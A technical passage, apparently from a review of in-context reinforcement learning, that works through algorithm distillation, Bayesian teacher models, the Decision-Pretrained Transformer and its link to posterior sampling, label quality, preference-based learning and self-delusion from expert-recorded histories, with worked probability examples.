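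The bandit experiment also tested a change in the task distribution. In 95% of cases, the reward was more likely under odd-numbered arms during training and under even-numbered arms in the test. The distilled model did nearly as well as UCB in the test, while RL² and expert distillation did not adapt. The ideal imitator of UCB reproduces it in every task, so a new task distribution changes only which histories are common. A model trained on reward, however, can earn more reward during training by favouring odd-numbered arms.

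The variety of training tasks also mattered. On Dark Key-to-Door, models trained on up to 18 tasks did not learn at all in new tasks. Models trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 learned best.

### Averaging over algorithms and stages of learning

Suppose the histories come from several source algorithms, and algorithm k produced a share p(k) of them. If the algorithms choose actions from the visible history alone, and the designer assigned them to tasks at random, the ideal prediction is

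p(a | h) = Σ_k p(k | h) π_k(a | h), with p(k | h) ∝ p(k) Π_t π_k(a_t | h_t),

where π_k(a | h) is the probability that algorithm k takes action a after history h. The factors for states and rewards cancel from the weights, because the environment responds in the same way whichever algorithm is acting. An algorithm's weight therefore depends on how well it explains the recorded actions, and not on how much reward it earns.

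For example, suppose half the histories in a two-arm bandit come from a player who always picks at random. The other half come from a player who starts at random but, with probability 0.9, repeats an arm that has just given a reward. After a first reward from arm 1, the ideal model predicts arm 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. If the player repeats arm 1, the probability that the history comes from the second player rises from 0.5 to 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. If arm 1 then gives another reward, the predicted probability of arm 1 rises to 0.76.

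The same averaging applies to the stages of one algorithm's learning. A segment of a learning history isn't labeled with its position, so the ideal model weights early and late stages by how well they fit the context. An empty context fits every stage of every task, so the first prediction averages over policies that head for different goals, which in practice means exploring. A context of skilled play fits only the late stages. This may be why the distilled model reached near-optimal play sooner when Laskin and colleagues filled its context with episodes from later in the source algorithm's training. It then improved on whatever policy they supplied, whereas the expert-distilled model largely maintained it.

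### Learning faster than the source

Imitation by itself gives no reason to expect a model better than its source. When the ideal model chooses the actions, the probability of a whole history contains the product of its predictions, and by the chain rule of probability

Π_t p(a_t | h_t) = Σ_k p(k) Π_t π_k(a_t | h_t).

The right-hand side is the frequency of those actions under the original mixture of algorithms. The ideal model therefore produces the same distribution of histories as its sources and earns their average reward. In the example above, its runs are a half-and-half mixture of random play and the better strategy. (Real networks also make prediction errors, and Lin and colleagues bound the effect of these on reward.)

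Laskin and colleagues report that distilled models learned faster than the algorithms they were trained to imitate. In the grid rooms and Watermaze, they attribute this to A3C's use of parallel copies of the agent. A3C learned from the pooled experience of 100 copies, but the team saved each copy's history separately. In each history, the policy therefore improves after about a hundredth of the steps that the improvement actually took.

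In a second experiment, the team ran A3C with a single copy instead of parallel copies on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. The transformer trained on these records also learned much faster than A3C.

Both results are consistent with the argument above, because in each case the transformer imitated an edited record in which improvement comes sooner. The actions in such a record depend on experience missing from the context, either what the other copies found or what happened in the nine deleted episodes. The transformer can match the faster improvement only if its own context contains enough information. Here it plausibly does, because A3C uses its data inefficiently. One rewarded visit reveals where the goal is, but A3C's small gradient steps need many such visits before the policy reliably goes there. If the source algorithm already extracted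 everything from each episode, a transformer trained on thinned records would learn to act more confidently than its own data justified.

The sources learned more slowly but ended with slightly higher rewards. The speed comparison also counts only steps in the test task. Collecting the records for the second experiment took about 205 million steps (2,048 × 2,000 × 50), so the faster learning saves steps overall only across many later tasks.

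One way to avoid the source algorithm's limits is to train the model to predict the best action for the task. Lee and colleagues did this, and it outperformed algorithm distillation in their comparison. Another way is to imitate a teacher that already uses its data well, such as a Bayesian algorithm.

### A Bayesian teacher for experiments

Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters*, apply this idea to trials that compare a treatment with a control. Subjects arrive one at a time with known characteristics x, such as age. The experimenter chooses the probability e(x) of giving each one the treatment, then sees the outcome. The experimenter aims to estimate the treatment's average effect as precisely as possible, rather than to maximise a reward.

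If outcomes have variance v_1 under treatment and v_0 under control, and n subjects take part, the variance of the estimated effect is about

(1/n) [v_1/e + v_0/(1 − e)].

The Neyman rule minimises this by assigning subjects in proportion to the standard deviations:

e = √v_1 / (√v_0 + √v_1).

With standard deviations of 3 under treatment and 1 under control, three quarters of the subjects should receive the treatment. The bracketed term is then 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, compared with 20 for an even split, so the same precision requires a fifth fewer subjects. When the design takes subjects' characteristics into account, the rule applies separately at each value of x.

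The experimenter doesn't know the variances, so the teacher estimates them. For each group, it keeps a posterior over the mean outcome and the mean squared outcome as functions of x, and subtracts the square of the first from the second to get the variance. It averages this variance over the posterior, puts the average into the Neyman formula, and keeps the resulting probability away from 0 and 1. How smoothly outcomes vary with x is also unknown, so the teacher keeps a posterior over the degree of smoothness too. Li and Simchi-Levi prove that the teacher's probabilities converge to the Neyman rule and that the final estimate reaches the smallest variance that any regular combination of design and estimator can achieve.

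The transformer trains with log loss to predict the teacher's assignments, so the ideal model copies the teacher exactly, as it did with UCB. An imperfect copy makes the final estimate less precise but does not invalidate the experiment. The estimate corrects for unequal assignment by weighting outcomes with the assignment probabilities, which the experimenter knows because the transformer outputs them.

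Li and Simchi-Levi's guarantee for the trained model covers only imitation and does not extend to the precision of the final estimate. With N recorded experiments and P weights, the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable in its class by at most order √(P/N), apart from logarithmic factors. This bound is uninformative for the network in the experiments. The attention matrices alone have over 8 million weights and training used at most 448,000 recorded experiments, so √(P/N) exceeds 4, while a model that always predicts 0.5 has a log loss of only 0.69.

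Li and Simchi-Levi's experiments use simulated subjects with a single characteristic. Over the first 100 or so subjects, the transformer approached the Neyman rule about as fast as the teacher did. After that the teacher kept improving, while the transformer levelled off at a gap of about 0.04 in the assignment probability. With very few subjects, the transformer was slightly closer to the rule than the teacher was, which they attribute to an informative prior learned in training. An exact copy would have reproduced the teacher's cautious early probabilities near 0.5, so this small advantage reflects imperfect imitation.

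They tested whether the transformer responds to variance by increasing the spread of outcomes in one group while keeping its average fixed. The treatment probability moved in the right direction in 95.6% of cases for the treatment group and 99.8% for the control group. Linear readouts recovered the treatment probability from the network's late layers but not the means and squared means that the teacher uses. They conclude that the network maps histories directly to probabilities, but a linear readout cannot rule out that the network represents the means and squared means nonlinearly.

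In a final test, the variances of the two groups differed by a factor of up to about 100, more than in training. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect over 100 simulated experiments, for each of two ways of predicting outcomes in the final estimate.

| Assignment rule | Bayesian ridge regression | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.229 | 0.259 |
| Imitating transformer | 0.207 | 0.205 |
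| Neyman rule with known variances | 0.198 | 0.181 |

The transformer reduces the error in both columns, but with only 100 runs, each entry has a sampling error of about 14%. Unless the rules were tested on the same random draws, the smaller improvement is within the sampling error. The comparison also omits the Bayesian teacher, so it does not show how much less precise the transformer is than the teacher it imitates.

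### A Bayesian teacher for language models

The transformers so far were trained only on records of the task. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) fine-tune existing language models on dialogues between a simulated user and a Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, and the user then reveals the right choice. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has a weight for each of these four features, set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0 leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

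The teacher, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal probability on all 624 possible users. After each choice, it eliminates the users who would have chosen differently and recommends the flight that scores highest under the average of the remaining users' weight vectors. After five rounds, it picks the same flight as the user in 81% of new sets of options.

Language models without the extra training did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 37 or 38% accuracy, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing, and hardly improved after the first round. The best model tested, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, and human participants reached 47% on a subset of the users. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning and extending the dialogue to 30 rounds did not help Gemma. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether later models trained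 to reason in words would need the same extra training.

They fine-tuned the three small models on 6,240 dialogues, ten per user. In Bayesian teaching, the model learns to predict the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. In oracle teaching, it learns from an assistant that has access to the user's preferences and is always right. The table gives final-round accuracy in percent for the original, oracle-taught and Bayesian-taught versions. The fine-tuning data included no hotels or shopping.

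| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

Bayesian teaching has the highest accuracy throughout, although its lead over oracle teaching is not statistically significant for Qwen on web shopping. The shopping result matters most in practice, because the task uses descriptions of real products and a Bayesian model of what shoppers want is hard to write down. Fine-tuning directly on shopping dialogues still works better.

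The advantage of Bayesian teaching over oracle teaching is puzzling given the log-loss derivation. If the label is the user's actual choice, the ideal output is the posterior probability of each choice, so oracle teaching should also produce a Bayesian predictor. That predictor should even be slightly more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant, which maximises the user's expected score rather than the probability of matching the user's choice. For example, if three possible users remain, and two slightly prefer flight 1 while the third strongly prefers flight 2, the Assistant may recommend flight 2.

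The explanation is probably that real training falls short of the ideal. The user's choice is partly unpredictable in early rounds, so it is a noisier label than the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation, which follows from the visible history. Oracle dialogues also never show a user correcting the assistant, though users often do so once the model makes its own recommendations.

In one control experiment, Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with a random wrong flight, and the resulting model barely beat the original Gemma. This noise would not harm an ideal learner, because a flight with posterior probability p becomes the label with probability 0.2 + 0.4p, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They infer that the Bayesian's educated guesses are what help, but the result fits the noisy-label explanation equally well. They also report that more dialogues brought no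 significant improvement, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the only problem.

Some of the gain may come from applying known preferences better rather than from better inference. The original Gemma was poor at applying them, since its recommendations did not improve when it was given the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words. But better flight comparison would help from the first round, so the rise in the Bayesian-taught Gemma's accuracy from 57% after one round to 76% after five must come from learning about the user. The Bayesian-taught models agree with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. They fall behind it when the options are very informative, where the Assistant becomes almost perfect and the fine-tuned Gemma stops improving.

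*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a later summary of the work, suggests that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. The transfer results support a narrower claim, because in all three tasks the model recommends an option from a short list and is then shown the right answer.

With 500 human users, the fine-tuned models did better than the Bayesian Assistant they were trained to imitate. The participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, and the Assistant permanently rules out a user's true preferences after one inconsistent choice. Gemma showed the same advantage with simulated users who made random errors in 10 to 60% of choices. Qiu and colleagues see this as a strength of language models over symbolic ones. A Bayesian model that allowed for occasional errors would be a fairer comparison,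 because the Assistant's weakness here comes from assuming that users never make mistakes.

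## Predicting the best action: the Decision-Pretrained Transformer

A transformer that copies a learning algorithm perfectly does exactly as well as that algorithm. In 2023, Lee and colleagues proposed the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which is trained to predict the best action in the task instead of copying an algorithm. Nobody specifies how the model should explore. The training label is the same whether the history is long or empty, and whether the recorded actions were good or bad.

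### How training works

Each training example takes four steps to make:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution.
2. Run a context algorithm in the task and record the history. The algorithm may act at random, follow a fixed policy or learn as it goes.
3. Draw a query state independently of the history. (A bandit has only one state, so this step drops out.)
4. Label the query state with the action that the task's optimal policy takes there.

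The designer can usually compute the label because the designer chose the task. In a bandit, the label is the arm with the highest payoff rate. When the best action is unknown, Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a reliable learning algorithm, even a slow one, in each training task.

Write h_j for the first j steps of the history, s for the query state, a* for the label and M for the model's output. The loss on one example is

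Σ_j −log M(a* | s, h_j).

The same label thus trains the model at every history length. With no history, the model can only learn how often each action is best across the training tasks.

Algorithm distillation needs records of an agent that improves over time. The histories used to train the Decision-Pretrained Transformer can consist of random actions, because they only have to contain information about the task.

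### Why the model explores

Suppose a two-arm bandit has success probabilities of 0.8 for arm 1 and 0.2 for arm 2 in task A, and the reverse in task B. After one success on arm 1, the ideal output gives that arm a probability of 0.8, because about 400 of every 500 training histories that begin with a success on arm 1 have the label "arm 1". Drawing actions from this output is Thompson sampling. As results accumulate, the chance of playing the worse arm, averaged over possible histories, falls from 0.5 in the first round to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.17 in the next three.

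The model never acts during training, and the loss does not reward gathering information. The model still explores when it is deployed because the same history can come from tasks with different best actions. Log loss heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so the ideal model spreads its probability over every action that may still be best. When the model samples from this distribution, it tries those actions, and the results narrow the distribution.

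This only works if the model samples its actions from its output probabilities. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.5 in every task, while arm 2 does so with probability 0.9 in 40% of tasks and 0.4 in the rest. Before any pull of arm 2, the ideal output is 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. A model that always took the most likely action would pull arm 1 forever, because arm 1's rewards are equally common in both kinds of task and so never change the output. In 40% of tasks, its expected reward would be 0.4 per round below that of the best arm. A model that samples would soon try arm 2 and learn from the rewards which kind of task it is in.

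Lee and colleagues therefore sample actions when the model works online, collecting its own history. Offline, where the model is given a fixed history and the goal is one good policy, they take the most likely action because there are no later rounds in which exploration could help. But the most likely action may not have the highest expected reward, because the labels record which arm is best but not by how much. In the example, if the history contains only pulls of arm 1, the offline rule picks arm 1 and earns 0.5 per round, although arm 2 would earn 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average.

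### The equivalence with posterior sampling

Posterior sampling draws one task from the posterior given the data from earlier episodes, then follows that task's optimal policy until the episode ends. Lee and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that, whatever the true task is, any given sequence of states and actions in the next episode is as likely under the model as under posterior sampling.

The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, so its output equals the true conditional probability of the label for every input. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that the error approaches zero as training data grow, if the model class is not too complex. They also assume sufficient coverage, meaning that any input that can occur in use can also occur in training. Finally, the training data must be compliant, meaning that the context algorithm chose its actions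 using only the visible history.

The last condition changes the model's input, and it matters only when an episode has more than one step. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor, 10 steps from either end, with a goal that is equally likely to be at either end. A posterior sampler picks an end and walks there in 10 steps. A model given only the agent's position and the earlier episodes assigns probability 0.5 to each direction at every position. Sampling actions from it produces a random walk, which takes 100 steps on average to reach an end.

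To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add the states and actions of the current episode so far to the input. In training, they fill these entries with arbitrary states and the best action in each. If the model's first step is to the left, it keeps going left, because left is the best action only in the task with its goal on the left. The first step was chosen at random, but the model treats it as a best action and so commits to one task for the whole episode, as a posterior sampler does.

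The proof goes through the episode step by step:

1. With compliant data, the factors for the recorded actions cancel, so the posterior p(τ | D) implied by training is the one the posterior sampler uses.
2. At the first state s_1, the sampler takes action a with probability Σ_τ p(τ | D) π*_τ(a | s_1), where π*_τ is the optimal policy in task τ. This is also the ideal prediction of the label.
3. After some steps, an observer who saw only the sampler's actions would give each task τ, as the one the sampler had drawn, a probability proportional to p(τ | D) Π_i π*_τ(a_i | s_i). The transitions come from the real task, so they cancel. The model's posterior given the added entries has the same form, so the next action has the same distribution too.

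The models in the experiments lack the added input. This makes no difference for bandits. For Markov decision processes, Lee and colleagues call the simpler model a convenient approximation, and they add in the final version of the paper that the exact model is possible but requires some undesirable design choices. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their navigation results.

### Two consequences for regret

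Because of the equivalence, known regret bounds for posterior sampling apply to the ideal model. Corollary 6.2 concerns Markov decision processes with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Over K episodes, the expected regret is at most of order

C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK),

apart from logarithmic factors. The constant C is an upper limit on how much more common any task is in testing than in training. If a task makes up 1% of training and 20% of testing, C is at least 20. Regret is never negative, so its average over the test tasks cannot exceed C times its average over the training tasks. If some test task never occurs in training, C is infinite and the corollary guarantees nothing.

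The bound is also loose for small problems. With 100 states, 5 actions, 100 steps per episode and C = 1, it falls below the largest possible regret only after about 5 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Corollary 6.3 shows how a model can do better than the algorithm that recorded its histories. In a linear bandit, each arm a has a fixed d-dimensional feature vector φ(a) and a mean payoff of ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩. The vector θ differs between tasks but is the same for all arms within a task, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. The context algorithm may be a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. Even then, the ideal model's regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T, whereas the usual bound for the context algorithm is of order √(AT), where A is the number of arms.

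The improvement is possible because the model learns to predict the labels rather than the recorded actions. Its ideal prediction uses the posterior under the true task distribution, in which the payoffs of different arms are related. The model doesn't need to be given the features, because this relation is reflected in how the labels vary with the histories. However, the corollary compares two upper bounds, and the model's bound is better only when d is smaller than √A.

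### Bandit experiments

Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 100,000 examples from five-armed bandits. They drew each arm's mean payoff uniformly between 0 and 1 and added normal noise with standard deviation 0.3. Histories had up to 500 pulls, and how often each arm was pulled varied at random from one history to the next.

In online tests on 200 new tasks, the model's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. The model stayed competitive when the noise level changed and when payoffs were only 0 or 1, neither of which occurred in training. These results show that it explores well, but they don't prove that it does posterior sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of this kind violate two necessary conditions for posterior sampling even when their performance is close to that of Thompson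 sampling.

Offline, the model matched Thompson sampling and clearly beat two simpler rules. One picks the arm with the highest average payoff, which can be an arm with a few lucky pulls. The other subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each arm's average, and so avoids arms with little data. Lee and colleagues did not expect this cautious rule to do well, because their histories were as likely to favour a bad arm as a good one. Choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean would have been a stronger comparison, because it minimises expected loss for a single choice.

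The linear bandits had ten arms and two features. The training data consisted of a million examples recorded with Thompson sampling that ignored the features. The trained model clearly outperformed that algorithm and came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB that knows the features. For ten arms and two features, the two bounds in Corollary 6.3 differ only by a factor of about 1.6, so the experiment supports the claim that the model exploits the linear structure better than the theory does.

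### Dark Room and other navigation tasks

In this version of Dark Room, the grid is 10 × 10, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the hidden goal. Lee and colleagues trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. They generated the training histories by taking random actions. The label for each query state was the next action on a path that goes vertically to the goal's row, then horizontally to the goal.

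Given a random history, with an average total reward of 1.1, the model earned an average of 61.5 in an unseen task. The best possible return, averaged over all goals in the room, is about 92. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a random history that never reaches the goal does not show where it is. When the history did include a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. Algorithm distillation did well with an expert's history but worse with a random one. Lee and colleagues point out that it is trained to produce a better policy than the one in the context, not necessarily the best one.

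Online, the model solved new tasks faster on average than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher return than RL². An agent trained from scratch with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, made no significant progress in the 40 episodes. The comparison may understate how well algorithm distillation can perform, because its context held only one episode, while Laskin and colleagues had needed two to four for near-optimal learning. Lee and colleagues partly compensated for this by training algorithm distillation to predict actions taken 100 episodes later in the learning history.

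The Bayesian theory does not explain the network's success on the 20 unseen goals. These goals have zero probability in training, so C in Corollary 6.2 is infinite, and an exact Bayesian with the training distribution as its prior would rule them out. The network behaves as if its prior were broader than its training set, as in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues. In a variant where the goal was fixed but the effects of the actions were shuffled, it also inferred the optimal policy for all 20 unseen shufflings from 100 steps of data.

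Lee and colleagues also tested the method on camera images in a three-dimensional room with four coloured boxes, one of which was the target. The model learned online more efficiently than algorithm distillation and RL², but there were only four tasks, so it was never tested on a new one. Network size made little difference in Dark Room, but cutting the training data to 10,000 examples hurt performance.

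*Vintix II* (2026) applied the method to many domains at once. Its output layer is a flow-based model, which generates a continuous action by gradually transforming random noise. The agent works with few or no demonstrations, but it cannot transfer to entirely new domains, partly because its input and output sizes are fixed.

### When the labels are imperfect

The method's most demanding requirement is knowing the best action to use as a training label. Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a PPO agent on each of the 80 Dark Room training tasks and using its actions as labels instead. When the histories also came from these agents, the model performed as well as the original and better than algorithm distillation on the same data. With random histories and PPO labels, it was slightly worse in some settings. Using PPO labels removes the need to know the optimal policy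 but adds computation, since each agent needed about 100,000 training steps.

Labels from a well-trained agent are nearly always right, but the ideal model reproduces whatever errors they contain. If 10% of the labels in the two-arm bandit named the wrong arm, the ideal model would still play the worse arm 10% of the time after identifying the task, and would keep losing 0.06 per round on average. Offline use would not suffer at that point, because it picks the most likely arm, which would still be the better one.

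Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, tried labels that contain no information about the best action. In their five-armed bandits, the label is a random arm, and the history contains extra pulls of that arm. In Dark Room, the label is the last action of a randomly acting agent. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed in both settings, with about a hundred times the bandit regret of the other methods and a return close to zero in Dark Room.

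Perfect training would not have helped, because the best way to predict the label in the bandit data is to guess the arm pulled most often in the history and ignore the payoffs. With five mean payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest averages 5/6, while an arm chosen without regard to payoffs averages 1/2. Such a model therefore earns a third of a point less per round, on average, than one that always picks the best arm, or about 167 points less over 500 rounds. The experiment confirms that the method depends on its labels. However, Berkes and colleagues describe the Dark Room data as an intentional worst case, and the PPO results show that modest errors in the labels can be nearly harmless.

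Their alternative, SPICE, predicts how much reward each action will bring and programs the Bayesian update explicitly. A transformer with several separate output heads estimates the value of each action. The average of the heads becomes a prior mean μ_0, and their disagreement becomes a prior variance v_0. If the noise variance is σ², this prior counts as much as N = σ²/v_0 real pulls. After n pulls with average payoff m, the estimate for an arm is

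(N μ_0 + n m) / (N + n).

The method then adds an uncertainty bonus, as UCB does, and takes the action with the highest total. In a bandit with T rounds, Berkes and colleagues bound its expected regret by

Σ_a [32σ² log T / Δ_a² + 4N_a |μ_0,a − μ_a|] + a constant,

where the sum runs over the worse arms, μ_a is the true mean payoff of arm a and Δ_a is its distance from the best. The first term grows as slowly as UCB's regret. The second is the price of a wrong prior and does not grow with T. They conclude that bad training data cost only a fixed amount.

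That fixed amount can be very large, because the sum leaves out errors about the best arm. Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.9, with noise of 0.3. After training, the prior mean is correct for the first arm but is 0.2 for the second, with the weight of ten pulls. The second arm's bonus grows only with the square root of log t, where t is the round, so the method first tries that arm after about a million rounds, by which point it has lost about 200,000 in total reward. The second term of the bound is zero here, so the unspecified constant has to cover that loss.

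A similar theorem for Markov decision processes gives regret of order H√(SAK) plus a constant. It assumes that the value targets computed from the history are correct on average, which is a strong condition because the targets partly depend on the network's own estimates.

In the experiments, SPICE learned quickly from the uninformative labels. In bandits it closely tracked ordinary UCB, which needs no training, so its advantage there is only over other trained models. The Dark Room result is more impressive because SPICE also did far better than PPO trained from scratch.

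In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) also train a transformer to predict actions, but they use the recorded actions as targets and multiply the loss for each one by exp(Adv/η). Adv is the action's advantage, or how much more reward it brings than the recording policy earns on average from the same state. A second transformer estimates the advantage from the history. The parameter η sets how strongly the weights favour good actions.

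In task A of the two-arm bandit, a recorder who picks at random earns 0.5 on average, so the advantages are 0.3 for arm 1 and −0.3 for arm 2. With η = 0.1, the weights differ by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, so training on the weighted random actions is almost the same as training on best-action labels. After one success on arm 1, the ideal model plays it with probability 0.799, compared with 0.8 under best-action labels. With η = 1, the factor is only 1.8, and the model stays much closer to random play. No weighting can teach the model an action that the recorder never takes, because the data contain no examples of it to weight.

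This method, the Decision Importance Transformer, matched Thompson sampling in bandits. In many navigation and continuous control tests, it performed comparably to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer without needing its labels. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains the transformer to estimate action values by Q-learning instead of predicting actions. The target for each action is its reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Weak data do less harm because the transformer is not trained to copy the recorded policy.

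### Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

All these methods need rewards in the history, but rewards can be hard to define consistently across tasks. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with preferences. At each step, the history records two candidate actions and which one an evaluator preferred. In a harder setting, it contains only a comparison between two whole episodes.

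The log-loss argument requires only a history whose probability depends on the task, so the history can contain comparisons instead of rewards. Suppose an evaluator prefers arm 1 to arm 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the difference between their payoff rates, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. In the two-arm bandit, g is 0.6 in task A and −0.6 in task B, so one comparison in favour of arm 1 raises the probability of task A from 0.5 to 0.65. A single payoff from arm 1 raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, so a comparison on this scale carries less information. The ideal model uses both in the same way.

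Dong and colleagues first tested this idea by changing only the history and keeping the best-action labels. They then dropped the labels too. For step-by-step comparisons, their method ICPO trains the policy to give the preferred action a higher probability than the rejected one. For whole episodes, ICRG trains a transformer to assign a reward to every step so that the preferred episode has the higher total, then passes these estimated rewards to the Decision Importance Transformer.

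In Dark Room with step-by-step comparisons, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer with full rewards did best overall, but the preference methods matched it when the history was high-quality. ICPO did about as well as the version with best-action labels. In a simulated task where a robot hand must reach an unknown position, ICPO outperformed both label-based models, including the one with full rewards. The team suggests that a single best action is a less informative label when actions are continuous. Comparing whole episodes gave weaker results, though in the robot task ICRG consistently beat the label-based preference model.

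These experiments do not yet show that ordinary preferences can replace expert labels. The step-by-step preferences came from a program that favoured the action with the higher advantage under the optimal policy. ICPO never sees a best-action label, but generating its preferences this way requires information about how good each action is when followed by optimal play, which is at least as much information as the labels require.

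## Histories recorded by someone who knew more

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs labels based on an expert's knowledge, but its theory requires that the actions in the histories not depend on that knowledge. In real records, they often do. A doctor picks a treatment after examining the patient, and the file shows only the treatment and the result. Each recorded action is therefore evidence about what the person knew. A model trained on the records learns to use that evidence, and its predictions are right as long as the person is acting. They go wrong when the model chooses the actions, because its choices aren't based on what the person knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion.

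### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The training records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A model trained on these records is right to give each box a 1/2 probability of being opened and, once the expert has opened box 1, to predict with certainty that the prize is inside.

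When the model chooses for itself, it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. It then adds that choice to the history and again predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model already predicts its training data perfectly.

The error comes from confusing two operations. Conditioning on an action means learning that it happened and updating on whatever might have caused it. Intervening, written do(a), means setting the action from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. For a task τ, an action a and an outcome o, the two posteriors are

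- conditioning: p(τ | a, o) ∝ p(τ) p(a | τ) p(o | τ, a);
- intervening: p(τ | do(a), o) ∝ p(τ) p(o | τ, a).

Only the factor p(a | τ) differs. In the example, it is 1 if the chosen box holds the prize and 0 otherwise, so conditioning on the choice reveals where the prize is before anyone looks inside. Without that factor, the probability stays at 1/2.

The right operation depends on what causes what. If someone placed the prize after seeing which box the player had picked, the choice would determine where the prize is, and conditioning would be correct. No one can distinguish the two situations using only records of choices and contents.

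### Two arms and a well-informed recorder

In the two-arm bandit, arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B, and arm 2 the reverse. Suppose the recorder knows the task and picks the better arm 90% of the time. The history shows one pull of arm 1, which did not pay. Conditioning on both the pull and the payoff gives task A the probability

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

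The payoff alone gives task A a probability of 0.20. The pull multiplies the odds of task A by nine and the failure divides them by four, so a failed pull raises the odds by a factor of 2.25. Further failed pulls widen the gap between the estimate from payoffs alone and the estimate that also counts the pulls.

| Failed pulls of arm 1 | Task A, conditioning on the pulls | Task A, payoffs alone |
|---|---|---|
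| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The middle column is correct for the recorder's own histories. Someone who knows the task and keeps pulling arm 1 has probably just been unlucky.

A model trained on these histories with best-action labels outputs the same numbers when it chooses the pulls itself. Suppose the task is B and the model first draws arm 1. Whatever the arm pays, the probability of choosing it again rises to at least 0.69, and each further pull of that arm raises the probability more. Working through the possible histories shows that the model settles permanently on the worse arm in about 36% of runs, and then loses 0.6 per round. Thompson sampling, which updates only on the payoffs, eventually finds the better arm.

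The trap also exists with a less reliable recorder. If the recorder picks the better arm more than about 70% of the time, the model's log odds drift the wrong way on average while it pulls the worse arm.

An imitator of the recorder has the same problem. An ideal imitator earns its source's average reward only if the source based its choices on the visible history alone. Here the recorder's first pull is rewarded with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, because the choice and the reward both depend on the task, whereas the imitator's first pull is rewarded with probability 0.5.

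Ortega and colleagues simulated such an imitator with five arms. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The best arm succeeds with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. If the imitator conditions on its own actions, even a failed pull therefore doubles the odds that the chosen arm is the best rather than any particular other one. In two of three twenty-round runs, the imitator that did this ended up mostly repeating a wrong arm. The one that treated its actions as interventions was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the pattern is what we would expect from these probabilities.

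Models trained to imitate drivers show a related failure, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats in the same framework. If the training images include the dashboard, the brake indicator predicts that the driver will keep braking. A model can learn to rely on the indicator instead of the hazard on the road, which causes both the braking and the indicator to light up.

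### The compliance condition

Lee and colleagues exclude hidden knowledge by requiring compliant histories. To state the condition formally, let β be the context algorithm, s_i the state at step i and h_{i−1} the history before it. The training histories are compliant if, at every step,

β(a_i | s_i, h_{i−1}; τ) is the same for every task τ.

They prove (Proposition 6.4) that any two compliant sources give the same ideal model if both can produce the same histories and the rest of training is the same. The proof uses the cancellation described earlier. Replacing β with another compliant rule changes only factors that are the same in every task, so the posterior does not change. The label depends on the task and the query state, so the ideal prediction does not change either.

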